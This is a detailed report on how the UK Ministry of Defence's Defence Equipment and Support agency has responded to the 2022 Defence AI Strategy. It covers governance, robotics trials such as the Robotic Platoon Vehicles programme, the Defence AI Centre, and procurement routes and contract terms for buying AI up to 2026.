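# Defence Equipment and Support and the UK's 2022 Defence AI Strategy

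## What the 2022 strategy promised about buying AI

Defence Equipment and Support is the agency of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) that buys, maintains and disposes of most of the equipment the British armed forces use. In June 2022 the ministry published a Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy and a policy on the ethics of military AI called "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible". In *Defence AI Strategy Launch*, a statement to Parliament, the procurement minister, Jeremy Quin, said the plans would "dramatically accelerate the adoption of AI-enabled systems and capabilities". The forces get most such systems through contracts, and the agency places a large share of those contracts, so much depended on what the ministry had committed its buyers to do, and how firmly.

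### The agency and its customers

The agency has its headquarters in Bristol and buys everything from fighter jets and patrol boats to food and protective clothing. It spent £13.257 billion on equipment and support in 2025-26, split about evenly between new purchases and upkeep, according to Defence Equipment & Support's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). That year it had 11,777 civilian and military staff, 666 live projects and 2,555 contracts, 609 of them new.

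Defence Equipment and Support does not decide what the forces need. The ministry has delegated most of the equipment budget to the front line commands: the Royal Navy, the Army, the Royal Air Force and Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, known until September 2025 as Strategic Command. Each command agrees a Command Acquisition and Support Plan with the agency, which sets out what the agency will deliver, for how much and by when. Head office uses performance indicators to hold the agency to account for delivery. The agency controls only its own running costs. It can advise a command on AI and draft contract terms, but it has little authority to buy a radar that can take new algorithms unless a command requests and pays for one.

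That arrangement has been changing since March 2025, when the ministry set up the National Armaments Director Group to put procurement, science, digital services, infrastructure and logistics under one leader. The ministry's web page *National Armaments Director Group* lists nine component areas, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the former Defence Digital. Defence Equipment and Support joined on 1 April 2025 and completed its integration a year later. In April 2026 the ministry announced in *NAD Group fully established as Deputy NAD Andy Start retires* that the group was complete and would oversee a single investment budget in place of eight. The commands' equipment money moves to the group from 2026-27.

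The agency remains an executive agency, a part of the ministry with delegated control over its staff and running costs, but Defence Equipment & Support describes that status as retained "for next year" and the agency's longer-term position as under review. Oversight has passed from the agency's board to an advisory board for the whole group. The agency's main delivery arm has become National Armaments Materiel, and its other parts now sit in business areas with different names. Staff keep their old terms, and the old delegated freedoms still apply within what the accounts call the "legacy boundary". These changes affect how the 2022 promises can be traced to the present, because an action the agency took in 2023 may have a successor in 2026 that belongs to the group.

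### Four objectives and no single owner

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) has four objectives. The ministry would become "AI ready", with the skills, data and computing to take on AI. It would adopt AI "at pace and scale", strengthen the British defence and security AI industry, and shape the technology's development abroad in line with democratic values. Buying comes up under the first three. The strategy also separates "AI Now", mature techniques that need little adaptation for military use, from "AI Next", research-led systems that might give a decisive edge in combat. Local teams were to find and acquire the mature products themselves, while the more ambitious work would probably start centrally, in the science and technology programme.

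The Defence AI Strategy states, "There is no single overall owner for AI in Defence." Head office sets policy and capability targets. Individual budget-holders and equipment programmes are responsible for most of the delivery, and Strategic Command was to make the results work together across the services. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, a head office team, and the Defence AI Centre share the job of keeping this work coherent. The unit handles policy and ethics, and the centre handles research and technical questions.

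Members of Parliament found this hard to follow. In March 2024 the chair of the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee, Emma Lewell-Buck, asked ministers and officials who was in charge. The sub-committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2024) records that they named the Secretary of State first. Day-to-day responsibility lay with the second permanent secretary, Paul Lincoln, who then described further roles for the deputy chief of the defence staff for military capability and for the chief information officer.

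Under what Lincoln called the hub and spoke model, the centre sets policy and standards, and each part of the ministry meets its own needs. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, then deputy commander of Strategic Command, gave the best case for it. He argued that useful AI needs the coder next to the soldier or analyst who will use it, which favours local control, but that some things have to come from the centre because units left alone will each buy their own cloud computing and their own copy of the same dataset. This is a reasonable account of the trade-off, but it leaves open who decides when a command and a central body disagree about what a new platform must be able to do. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), in its account of the sector, quotes the retired Air Marshal Edward Stringer, who told the same inquiry that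 good people were working "within a slightly fragmented system".

### Where the agency appears by name

The strategy's body text names Defence Equipment and Support twice. One mention is in its description of the Defence AI Centre, which was to combine expertise from Defence Digital, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the agency's Future Capability Group, which tests and buys novel technology. The centre had reached initial operating capability in April 2022, two months before the strategy was published, so the agency's part in it was already under way.

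The other, more important mention names the agency as one of four bodies that "will establish a comprehensive framework" for how the UK Ministry of Defence tests, assures, certifies and regulates systems containing AI. The others are head office, the Defence AI Centre and the Defence Safety Authority. Assurance here means gathering evidence and using it to argue how far a system can be trusted. The ministry planned for the framework to cover human operators as well as the machine, and to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, the test the ministry already applies to safety-critical equipment. Testing would continue throughout a system's life because some AI systems keep learning after they enter service.

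This is the only firm promise in the strategy that binds the agency by name. Four bodies share the job of writing the framework, with no lead body and no deadline, so any of them could easily leave the work to the others. The count of two covers the strategy's written text but not Annex A, a one-page diagram of AI governance in the UK Ministry of Defence's PDF edition.

### The firm commitments

The rest of what the strategy says about acquisition uses "we" to mean the whole ministry. Many of the lists open with "we will", but the verbs that follow are often ones like "explore" or "champion", which commit nobody to a result.

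One of the strategy's firm commitments concerns intellectual property. The UK Ministry of Defence said it would "ensure" that AI research and acquisition programmes have suitable procurement, commercial and intellectual property strategies for later purchases and operations. This addresses a common problem in software, where a department pays for a promising prototype and then finds that it lacks the rights to modify it, retrain it or let another firm maintain it. Settling those rights at the research stage is cheaper than buying them later from a supplier who knows that the customer has no alternative. The duty falls on each programme, so Defence Equipment and Support is responsible for it in the programmes it runs.

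In a less noticed promise, the ministry said it would collect more data for AI by insisting that the software it buys be "instrumented", with care for people's privacy and rights. Instrumented software logs what its users do with it and how well it performs, and those logs can train or correct later models. Only a buyer can impose this requirement, because it has to be in the specification or the contract. This is perhaps the easiest commitment for an outsider to check, by looking for the clause in the contract.

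The ministry also promised to build AI software in mixed teams that include users, technologists, the officials who sponsor a capability and the people who acquire it "throughout design and development". The agency's staff would then join a project at the start, rather than after the requirement is finished, as in the older process.

The strategy promised that the ministry would require the owners of its information to open curated datasets to developers "wherever possible". Where the data was too sensitive, the ministry would "explore options" for synthetic substitutes, artificial data with the same general properties, which the Defence AI Centre would manage. The ministry admitted that much of its data was poorly organised or highly classified, so it could easily end up withholding more than it opened. It was more definite about equipment, promising companies "far greater access" to its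 specialist computing and test facilities. The agency was not chiefly responsible for delivering any of this, since the duty sits with whoever owns the information, but firms bidding for its contracts would still be affected.

### The softer ones

The strategy used some of its weakest wording for the idea with the largest consequences for the agency. The UK Ministry of Defence undertook to "explore the mandating of equipment programmes to be 'AI ready'". This meant future ships, aircraft and vehicles whose sensors and weapons may need to run AI on board, for instance to recognise patterns, without a link to a distant data centre. Such equipment needs spare computing power, electrical supply and cooling, and interfaces that accept new software. These features are far cheaper to design in than to add later. A mandate would have given the agency a reason to insist on them even when a command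 was trying to save money, but a promise to explore one does not.

The strategy used slightly stronger wording for open architectures, which the ministry would "champion" to avoid dependence on a single vendor. In an open architecture, the rules by which components connect are published, so a buyer can replace one company's sensor or algorithm with another's. The strategy includes a working example, a sensor network called SAPIENT. The ministry owns its interface standard, and in some trials new components joined the network with no integration time. The ministry therefore knew how to use an open architecture, but it did not say that its contracts would require one.

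The Defence AI Strategy promised to "explore opportunities to streamline procurement" for small digital purchases, so that a proof of concept could more easily become a bought product. It put "small" in quotation marks but gave no figure. It also promised to explore adapting commercial processes so that AI companies new to defence could understand its constraints.

Faster commercial models fit neither group, because the ministry described them as work already under way. It was "testing more rapid processes" and "streamlining commercial models" so that it could contract at the speed of young technology firms. The strategy did not give the time a contract took in 2022 or the time one should take, and without those two numbers nobody can tell whether the work succeeded.

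Last come nine expectations of suppliers. Four of them could become contract terms without much difficulty. Suppliers should:

- seek clarification on ethics and safety, and prove that their products meet MOD standards;
- disclose limitations, possible misuses and their own uncertainties fully enough for later owners to diagnose faults;
- keep a channel open for repair and testing, and stay accountable for the system through its whole life;
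- show by rigorous testing that it works with other suppliers' systems before deployment.

The other five expectations concern suppliers' outlook. Suppliers should understand that equipment has to function in contested environments, work on the ministry's actual problems, accept that AI is not always the right solution, engage with the people who will use a system or be affected by it, and keep up with research on technical safety. The ministry planned to pursue all nine expectations through codes of conduct drawn up with industry and academic forums. Such codes guide willing suppliers, but the agency has no remedy against a supplier that ignores an expectation unless the contract includes it.

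### Deadlines, and a refresh that did not appear

The strategy was more specific about delivery than about its commitments. Every command, major budget-holder and "enabling organisation", including Defence Equipment and Support, had until mid-December 2022, six months after publication, to send head office a formal response. Each would then write its own AI plan or give AI a prominent place in its other plans. The second permanent secretary and the vice chief of the defence staff would be responsible for an overall implementation plan and conduct an annual "AI Stocktake". After two years, the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit would lead an update of the strategy and a review of every organisation's plans. The UK Ministry of Defence did not commit to publishing the responses, the implementation plan or the stocktakes.

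By the March 2024 hearing, the Army had published its own strategy, and Copinger-Symes expected Strategic Command to produce separate approaches for fields such as medicine and digital services. Lincoln told the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee that the ministry had made "substantial progress" on the actions under all four objectives, and offered to set out the details in a letter. Lewell-Buck told the procurement minister, James Cartlidge, that witnesses saw a "say-do gap" and no obvious measures of success. He conceded that capturing results across the whole enterprise "is not straightforward". He gave one measurable example, the use of AI in maintaining Wildcat helicopters, which had kept more of them available to fly. In January 2025 the full House of Commons Defence Committee found "a gap between the department's rhetoric and the reality". Both the claim of progress and the criticism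 concern the ministry as a whole, so neither establishes how well the agency performed.

The refresh was due in June 2024, a few weeks before a general election that brought in a new government. There is no public sign that it took place. The committee was still citing the June 2022 edition when it reported six months after the due date, and in May 2026 the government's website carried the same text and no newer version. There may have been an internal revision, but not one that suppliers could use. The original was arguably already dated when it was published. A witness at a House of Commons hearing in February 2024 recognised "whole paragraphs" from work that he and his colleagues had written in 2018.

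### What directs policy now

The ministry has added other documents alongside the 2022 strategy rather than replacing it. JSP 936, its binding policy on dependable AI, dates from November 2024. In May 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard cited it in a written answer (*Ministry of Defence*, 2025) as the standard for using AI in routine operations. The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 recommended a protected fund for defence AI. In October Pollard reported "good progress" on the fund's components in another written answer (*Defence*, 2025), but left its scope for a later announcement.

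The clearest recent direction came on 10 June 2026 in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), an open letter from the UK Ministry of Defence to all defence staff. The Defence Secretary, John Healey, signed it with four senior colleagues, including Rupert Pearce, the National Armaments Director, who heads the group that now contains the agency. They announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to put AI into intelligence analysis, electronic warfare, operational planning and drone swarms. They also promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI", to which each area of Defence will respond with detailed implementation plans. They did not mention the 2022 strategy, but the method is much the same, with a central document followed by a plan from every part of the organisation. This time the agency's plan will presumably form part of the group's.

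The signatories said they would "look to create" a fast, modular, open-architecture procurement model that avoids dependence on one vendor and reduces friction for small British firms. Four years earlier, the UK Ministry of Defence had promised to champion open architectures for the same reason, and the new commitment is worded no more firmly. The ministry also plans to work with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to "explore" ways of rapidly evaluating any model from any supplier. This overlaps with the testing and assurance framework that Defence Equipment and Support and three other bodies were to establish under the 2022 strategy.

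The new Strategic Approach does not appear to have been made public by early December 2026, and the government has since changed. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, signed an agreement with Ukraine in August that gives Britain battlefield data for training military AI, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report that the Defence Investment Plan sets aside more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030. They want mandatory testing to accompany the money, and they describe worry in Westminster that reliance on American technology could expose Britain to a "kill switch". The agency's successors are buying under a 2022 strategy that nobody has publicly updated or withdrawn, a binding policy on dependability, and a letter from a Defence Secretary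 in the previous government.

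## How the agency organised itself for AI

Defence Equipment and Support committed to AI a year before the ministry published its AI strategy. In May 2021 the agency launched its own plan, DE&S 2025, in response to the government's review of security and foreign policy. The agency's *DE&S launches new Strategy* lists the plan's five priorities. Under one, "accelerated digital solutions", the agency promised to apply AI and data science to its delivery work and to open centres of expertise.

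The Defence AI Strategy then required the agency to produce a formal response, followed by its own plans. The ministry did not commit to publishing the responses, so outsiders can follow the agency's intentions more easily in its public strategies, corporate plans and accounts. They can judge these documents by the ministry's own test of whether AI has a prominent place.

### Plans and accounts, 2021 to 2026

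Defence Equipment & Support did not organise itself for AI in 2022. Its *Corporate Plan 2022/23* (2022) covers three years of work and mentions AI and machine learning only in passing. For equipment, the agency listed AI and cloud computing among the tools that would help the forces, other departments and allies make fast decisions from shared data. For its own work, it planned to use more machine learning and "digital twins", virtual copies of equipment that engineers can test more quickly than the equipment itself. It set no target, date or budget for either.

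To prepare for AI, the agency intended to identify 6,000 datasets it could trust for urgent decisions in a conflict. It had also run 1.5 million automated transactions, which it valued at £4 million and the work of 134 full-time staff. Automation of this sort usually follows fixed rules, and the agency did not call it AI. The datasets were arguably the more useful preparation, because unreliable training data makes a model's answers unreliable.

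AI had a larger place in the refreshed strategy of September 2023, which Zach West, on secondment from the missile maker MBDA, summarised for the trade body ADS. The agency planned to use AI and digital analytics to make better-informed decisions and keep more equipment available, and to combine AI with digital twins to bring complex new platforms into service faster. West thought the move towards emerging technology, including AI, was the main change since 2021 and attributed it to the war in Ukraine. He wrote mostly about AI that the agency and its suppliers would use in their own work, and little about buying weapons or sensors that contain it.

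The refresh also led to new units. In *TOMORROW*, an article in the agency's magazine Desider, Future Capability Group head James Gavin described three planned "control centres" that would increase availability, cut delivery times and make new equipment work together across the forces. By 2025-26 the agency had a Defence Availability Centre, a Digital Engineering Centre and a Battlespace Integration Centre, which closely match those purposes. Its organisation chart also showed an "Artificial Intelligence & Automation" unit. In *Delivering change to drive excellence*, the agency credits the Digital Engineering Centre's technology with cutting the time to one project's decision point from three years to five weeks. The agency chose that example itself, and a quicker decision does not guarantee quicker delivery.

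Defence Equipment & Support spent £15 million, about 1 per cent of its operating costs, on outside support for developing AI tools in 2025-26, according to its accounts. This was the main reason its spending on "other professional services" rose from £14.1 million to £33.8 million. Much of that increase may be reclassified spending, so the real growth in AI work could have been small. The agency's IT and telecommunications costs fell by £11.3 million in the same year, which it attributes to moving AI tool development from that heading to external assistance.

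This money came from the agency's running costs, not from the far larger equipment budget. The finance director, David Johnson, gives two examples of AI tools in development, one to determine the VAT due on purchases and one to forecast spending. He expects them to reduce manual effort and thinks the rest of the National Armaments Director Group might use them too. The accounts have no separate line for AI in equipment. This is partly a problem of definition, since AI is often one component of a radar or a drone and has no price of its own.

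None of the agency's six performance indicators for 2025-26 is about AI. They cover availability, safety, strategic milestones, project cost and time, the benefits of internal change, and staff engagement. None of its nine strategic risks is about AI either. The agency reports that its graduate and apprentice recruitment focused on emerging skills, including digital and AI, but does not say how many people it recruited. Planned work exceeded the capacity of its workforce by 14.3 per cent that year. A shortage that large is a good reason to want automation, but it also makes it harder to spare staff to introduce it.

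### The Future Capability Group

The Future Capability Group, which the agency later renamed Future Capability Innovation, was the part of the agency closest to military AI. Defence Equipment & Support's *Future Capability Innovation (FCI)* puts its size at over 100 people, about 1% of the agency's staff. The group also worked on much besides AI, such as promoting 3D printing so that units could make spare parts where they needed them. About 40 printers were in use across the forces.

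An idea normally reached the group after another organisation had shown that it might work. That organisation could be a command's own innovation hub, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, or the Defence and Security Accelerator, which runs competitions for new ideas. The group then explored the technology to reduce the technical and commercial risk, usually before a formal equipment project existed. It worked out what the equipment could do, what the forces should ask for and what sort of contract would suit it. If the idea proved viable, one of the agency's core delivery teams took over and turned it into a regular purchase.

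Gavin contrasted his staff with traditional teams, which deliver approved programmes, and gave "Fail Fast" as one of his staff's principles. By that principle, a trial that ends without a purchase can still be money well spent if it stops the Army from ordering the wrong vehicle. The group is hard to judge from outside because its main product was advice to the commands, and outsiders mostly see the contracts. The hand-over was the weak point because the commands held the equipment money, so even a successful trial could lead to a purchase only if one of them had room in its budget.

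The group was also supposed to try out new ways of working for the rest of the agency. One was Futures Lab, a service that gave the forces urgent access to experts in companies and universities. Another was the Heavy Lift Challenge, an uncrewed aircraft project for which the group and the Royal Navy developed a faster buying process. The agency wrote in its 2022 corporate plan that it "must institutionalise this way of working". The plan did not give the time saved by the new process or mention any AI in the aircraft.

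### A share in the Defence AI Centre

The agency took part in the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre through the group. In July 2022 Defence Digital's *The Defence AI Centre* (2022) announced that the centre was operational and jointly led by its three founding bodies. It was meant to promote AI, provide common services and expertise for local teams to use, and run some projects itself. The centre describes itself as a federated organisation with a core team from the three bodies. Defence Digital contributed its software arm, the Digital Foundry, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory contributed its cyber and information systems division.

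Within the federation, the agency specialised in robotics, which suited a group already running trials of uncrewed vehicles. The other two bodies handled data platforms and basic research. At a meeting in May 2022, teams from across the centre presented work on AI for uncrewed ground vehicles, language processing for defence problems, and navigation that lets drones approach a target more covertly. Gavin called AI a priority for his group and said the centre helped the three bodies share information and align their plans.

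In April 2023 the group also supplied a manager. Defence Equipment & Support's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre* reports that Hugh Woodward, an experienced portfolio manager, returned from the Cabinet Office to head the centre's headquarters and strategy team. He said the centre was working with others in the ministry to publish good practice guides and standards, so that teams could use AI with some assurance. The post gave the agency a role in the centre's planning, but not control of it. The centre had its own chief, who at its launch was Air Commodore David Rowland of the RAF. Its guidance is therefore the joint work of several MOD bodies, including the agency. The agency does not say how many of its other staff worked there.

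### Robots for the platoon

The agency opened the Expeditionary Robotics Centre of Expertise in 2021-22, one of three such centres launched that year, as the 2021 strategy had promised. The Future Capability Group ran it with the Army and the Royal Navy from the agency's headquarters in Bristol and the Army's BattleLab in Dorset. It brought together specialists from the forces, government, universities and industry to assess risky but quickly maturing technology, including uncrewed aircraft, autonomous resupply of troops, and teams of soldiers and machines.

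One of the centre's projects, the Robotic Platoon Vehicles programme, began before the centre existed. Announcements also call it Remote Platoon Vehicles or Remote Patrol Vehicles. The Army wanted to know whether uncrewed ground vehicles could make a platoon, a unit of about 30 soldiers on foot, more effective in combat. The Future Capability Group planned to buy a few vehicles at a time, in three rounds that it called spirals, and to work out the requirement from the trials.

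Defence Online (2020) reported the first contract in March 2020. Marlborough Communications Limited, a British supplier, won £1.5 million to provide four vehicles developed by Praesidium Global, an Australian company. That comes to £375,000 each if the contract covered nothing else. The trials were to test four uses:

- resupplying soldiers in the field;
- carrying part of their load;
- evacuating casualties;
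- providing power for a platoon's electrical equipment.

All four are jobs for a small truck, which could do them by remote control with little or no AI. Marlborough teamed up with Israel Aerospace Industries for the second round and won a contract for another four vehicles, as Cranny-Evans reported in *MCL-IAI team awarded contract for UK's RPV programme*.

AI was more important in the third round, which went to the Canadian branch of the German company Rheinmetall. Defence Connect's *Rheinmetall lands UK Robotic Platoon Vehicles contract* records an order for four surveillance versions of the company's Mission Master vehicle. The contract probably dates from about 2021-22, because the announcement describes the robotics centre as "newly formed". Silent Sentinel, a British firm, supplied the cameras and other electro-optical sensors (Savage, *Silent Sentinel to equip British Army UGVs with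 electro-optical systems*).

Rheinmetall called its four vehicles a "wolf pack". According to Mönch's *Rheinmetall Awarded Third Experimentation Contract*, the vehicles use AI to communicate with each other and maintain a shared picture of their surroundings. They can pass on a target's position and "slew to cue", which means that one vehicle's sensor turns towards something another has detected. One operator manages the whole pack and can concentrate on the mission instead of driving each vehicle. If that works in the field, it answers the objection that every robot in a platoon takes a soldier out of the fight to steer it. But this is the supplier's description at the time of sale, and it does not establish how well the AI coped with mud, jamming or an enemy trying to fool it.

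Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Rheinmetall wins bid for Spiral 3 of UK's Robotic Platoon Vehicles program* adds that the programme would end with delivery of the third round, and that Rheinmetall hoped to continue its work with the robotics centre. No trial results have come to light, nor has any order to equip ordinary platoons with one of the three designs. The Army may have learned a good deal from twelve vehicles and used it in later requirements, but on the available evidence the programme was a modest, sensibly staged experiment that did not put a vehicle into service.

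### Into UK Defence Innovation

The agency lost its Future Capability Innovation team to UK Defence Innovation, which the ministry launched on 1 July 2025. UK Defence Innovation's *A new era for Defence Innovation* lists the team alongside the other bodies the new organisation absorbed: the Defence and Security Accelerator, the Defence Innovation Unit and the commands' innovation hubs. Healey (2025), in *UK Defence Innovation and Cyber & Specialist Operations Command*, told Parliament that UK Defence Innovation would be the focal point for innovation in the ministry. It has a protected budget of at least £400 million a year and was due to be fully operational by July 2026.

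It is less clear what happened to the group's hundred or so staff. At the launch the ministry assured companies that the accelerator's competitions and services would continue during the move, but it did not explain what would happen to the agency's staff. A week later techUK's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025) described the team as "formerly within DE&S". Yet according to the agency's accounts, no functions moved into or out of it in 2025-26. Its average workforce fell by 683 that year, but the agency attributes the loss of civilian staff to attrition under a ministry-wide limit on recruitment. The staff may have begun working for the new organisation while remaining on the agency's payroll, or the move may not have met the accounting definition of a transfer.

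The agency's place in the Defence AI Centre is also uncertain, because it held that place through the Future Capability Group. The centre's web page lists the group under its old name and as part of the agency, so it doesn't show who represents equipment buyers there now.

Since April 2026 UK Defence Innovation and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory have belonged to a business area called National Armaments Innovation. The agency's former delivery teams are in another, National Armaments Materiel. A promising trial used to stay inside a single agency, but now has to move from one business area to the other before anyone can buy the equipment in quantity. However, the National Armaments Director now has authority over both areas and the investment budget, so one leader could in principle fund the step from trial to purchase, which used to depend on a command.

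RUSI, a London defence think tank, pointed out in *Same, Same but Different?* (2025) that the ministry had set up innovation bodies before, and argued that the new one would need resources and a change of culture to deliver quickly and at scale.

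## Commercial routes for software, data and AI-ready equipment

Buying a technology after a successful trial requires a suitable contract as well as a budget. Since 2022 the Ministry of Defence has opened several faster routes for buying software and new technology. Defence Equipment and Support runs few of them, though its teams can use most. The new routes have mainly shortened the wait for a contract, and the ministry has done less to specify what an AI contract should contain.

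### The standard acquisition cycle

The ministry takes most equipment through a six-stage cycle called CADMID, after the initials of the stages. In the concept stage, officials and military users work out what capability they need and what might provide it. During assessment they compare the options and try to reduce the technical and financial risks. The ministry then commits to a design, which the contractor develops and proves in the demonstration stage and builds in the manufacture stage. Once the equipment is in service, the agency arranges repairs and upgrades, sometimes for decades, until disposal.

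This order makes sense for a frigate. Changing a half-built ship is expensive, so the ministry is right to settle the design first, and a ship that passes its acceptance trials will perform much the same a year later. Software, by contrast, involves little manufacturing because it costs almost nothing to copy, and its developers keep changing it after delivery.

AI fits the cycle even less well, Di Cooke argues in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A model becomes less accurate as its surroundings change or an enemy adapts, so a system that tested well can fail six months into use. The model also depends on data, and the buyer needs rights to that data as much as to the hardware. Judging whether a model is reliable and secure takes technical knowledge that procurement staff have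 not usually had. The ministry has begun to vary its approach by type of purchase, but Cooke finds that it still has no separate acquisition path for software or AI.

### Futures Lab and Commercial X

The agency's own route, Futures Lab, covers the period before the cycle begins. According to techUK, it is a "pre-concept framework" that replaced Niteworks, a partnership between the ministry and industry. Companies and universities could use it to explore an idea and perhaps build a demonstrator. The Future Capability Group, which ran it, was also moving towards buying in small steps and giving users early versions for operational use.

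Futures Lab could give the agency a better specification for an AI system, but the main purchase still had to go through the six stages. It is unclear whether the service continued after the group moved into UK Defence Innovation in 2025.

Commercial X is a ministry team set up in 2022 to buy digital and experimental technology faster, and it is now part of the National Armaments Director Group. Its officers handle contracts worth up to £50 million. Senior leaders have given them simpler approvals and more freedom to take risks than commercial teams normally have. DSEI Gateway's *Commercial X* (2025) reports that more than 40 officers were working on 434 projects with the front line commands, Defence Digital and the agency, but does not give the agency's share.

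The 2022 strategy promised faster contracts but did not state how long they took. By December 2025, Commercial X had delivered 580 contracts in an average of 31 days each, 47 per cent faster than similar purchases, according to the Ministry of Defence (2026). In February 2026, Pollard put the total at about 650, with the same average.

If those percentages are right, similar purchases took about two months without Commercial X, so the typical saving is around four weeks. That helps a small firm waiting for income, but complaints about defence procurement are usually about delays of years. The average was also published without a starting point, which matters because officials can spend months settling a requirement before work on a contract begins. There is no separate figure for AI, and the total includes work on DragonFire, a laser weapon, and on hypersonic technology.

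Commercial X also runs two marketplaces for smaller suppliers. Under the Neutral Vendor Framework for Innovation, launched in September 2024, the company Constellia manages a pool of accredited firms that any government department can use. In its first year, the framework produced 12 contracts worth about £8 million. Defence Online reported that in one round Commercial X used it to put 13 suppliers on contract in ten weeks, with the largest contract worth £4 million. The Dynamic Market, which opened in July 2025, lets firms join at any time and lets buyers run small competitions among them. Both marketplaces seem well suited to experiments, but the sums so far are tiny compared with the agency's annual spending of more than £13 billion.

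### Buyers who understand AI

Commercial X and the Defence AI Centre have written guidance and training called "How to buy AI". The Ministry of Defence describes it as the first of its kind for defence and has shared it with other departments and NATO. Commercial X also has a programme that teaches commercial officers to write contracts for work whose end product is still unknown. The first recruits joined in March 2025.

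The training addresses a weakness that the House of Commons Defence Committee identified in January 2025. According to CSIS's summary, the committee found that AI expertise had limited influence on acquisition decisions and that the ministry was short of AI staff. The committee wanted the ministry to accept more risk and shorter development cycles, and named complex procurement and slow security clearance as barriers to new suppliers. Computer Weekly reported that the committee found "pockets of excellence" but thought the ministry still treated AI as a novelty. The committee also credited Commercial X with significant success in simplifying procurement for smaller businesses.

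The government replied in April 2025, in the Defence Committee's *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025). About a year later, Cooke still judged the procurement workforce unready for the amount of AI it would have to buy. She proposed basic training for every procurement officer, because AI increasingly comes inside products sold for other purposes. An officer buying a maintenance service, for example, might not realise that a model decides which parts to replace. Staff who handle riskier purchases would take a specialist course, and the agency would make both levels a formal requirement for its commercial staff, which suggests that the existing course is optional for them. The number who have taken it is not publicly known.

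### From staged upgrades to a three-month lane

In 2024 the ministry changed the rules for its whole equipment programme, including the agency's projects. After an inquiry, a Commons committee had reported major problems within the agency and wider faults across defence that made it hard to buy equipment well. The ministry responded with the Integrated Procurement Model, which applied to major new programmes from April. A central design authority oversaw the model, while the agency's teams continued to manage their own projects.

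The model replaced the milestones of initial and full operating capability with a "minimum deployable capability", the least worth sending to the forces. Later upgrades, called spirals, would add the rest. The procurement minister told the Commons in March 2024 that the default limits would be three years for digital programmes and five for platforms (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

Staged upgrades suit AI well, since soldiers can use one version of a model while developers train the next. However, a plan for upgrades does not by itself oblige a supplier to hand over data or retrain a model at an agreed price. A model chosen at the start of a three-year programme could also be several generations old by the end.

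The National Armaments Director Group introduced a "segmented" approach on 1 April 2026, with a different target for each type of purchase. The agency's delivery teams now work within this approach. UK Defence Journal reported the targets from a written answer by Pollard, and Naval Technology lists software and AI in the fastest segment.

| Segment | Examples | Earlier average | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
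| Major platforms | Tanks, frigates, aircraft | Six years | Two years |
| Modular upgrades | Communications, sensors, weapons | Three years | One year |
| Rapid commercial exploitation | Software, AI, off-the-shelf drones | None given | Three months |

CSIS compares the three-month lane with an earlier average of 6.5 years to award a contract worth more than £20 million, but the two figures describe different purchases. The older average covers all large contracts, presumably including ships and armoured vehicles, while the new lane is for products that mostly exist already. Commercial X was signing contracts in 31 days before the lane opened, so three months might be slower for a small software purchase. The target would be a real advance for larger AI contracts, but there is no published average for those.

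Few results are available yet. In October 2026 the new Defence Secretary, Wes Streeting, told a House of Lords committee that the average time for major platforms had fallen from six years to just under five since the Strategic Defence Review, according to Forces News' *Change needed, but progress being made to procure kit for Armed Forces*. The review came out in June 2025, ten months before the segmented approach began, so the new system can't account for all of the fall. Pearce, the National Armaments Director, said his staff had metrics to track all three targets, but no result for the three-month lane has been found.

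According to Pollard's answer, buyers have chosen at least one of six new "commercial pathways" for more than 300 procurements since March 2025. The pathways help buyers use the flexibility in current procurement law. The figure is evidence that buyers are interested in the pathways, but not that procurement has become faster. Forces News' *Want to be ready for war in 1,000 days* reported that in November 2026 the Lords committee was still asking for quicker procurement and less caution about new technology.

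The segments are also hard to apply to AI inside larger equipment. An algorithm bought on its own falls under the three-month target. The same algorithm could fall under the one-year target as part of a sensor upgrade, or the two-year target as part of a new frigate. Much of the AI that the agency buys is likely to be embedded in this way, and the main contractor may choose the model, leaving the agency no separate competition to run.

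### The Army's framework for decision software

The Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence framework is more specific to AI. Its main purpose is to supply ASGARD, a British Army programme that uses AI to help land forces decide faster once their sensors have found a target. The buyer is the ministry's ASGARD commercial team at Corsham in Wiltshire. The notices do not name Defence Equipment and Support, but the agency could become a customer because other defence bodies may place orders through the framework.

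The Ministry of Defence's tender notice, *Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAD) Open Framework* (2025), estimates the framework's value at £180 million before tax over four years. It lists that sum beside each of five categories of work, with a note that the categories may share the money. The framework is often described as worth £900 million, a figure that appeared in UK Defence Journal's *MOD sets out 900m framework for AI decision tools* in August 2025 and that CSIS repeated. The larger figure probably comes from counting the £180 million five times.

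In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence (2026) announced 26 successful suppliers and confirmed a spending ceiling of £180 million, with no commitment to reach it. The suppliers include Oracle, BT and defence technology firms such as Anduril and Helsing, and 14 are small or medium-sized British companies. In practice, the contracts give these firms the right to compete for work, and the award notice lists each at a nominal value of £1.

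To place an order, the ministry can send a problem statement to the suppliers in one category, score their replies on quality and price, and give the work to the highest scorer. It can also reopen the framework to new firms, which an ordinary framework does not allow. The five categories cover data integration, tools for developing models, applications, computing at the front line, and expert services. The ministry has no single pricing model and will agree payment terms for each order. Buyers can therefore tailor the terms for data and retraining to the job, but they could also omit those terms.

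### Rights to data and models

Ministry contracts use standard defence conditions, or DEFCONs, several of which deal with intellectual property. DEFCON 703 gives the ministry ownership of what a contractor creates under the contract. DEFCON 705, for research, leaves ownership with the contractor and gives the ministry rights to use the results. DEFCON 91 covers software. CSIS argues that the ministry wrote these conditions for patents, designs and technical documents, and that none properly covers the training data, model weights, evaluation data and configuration files that an AI system depends on.

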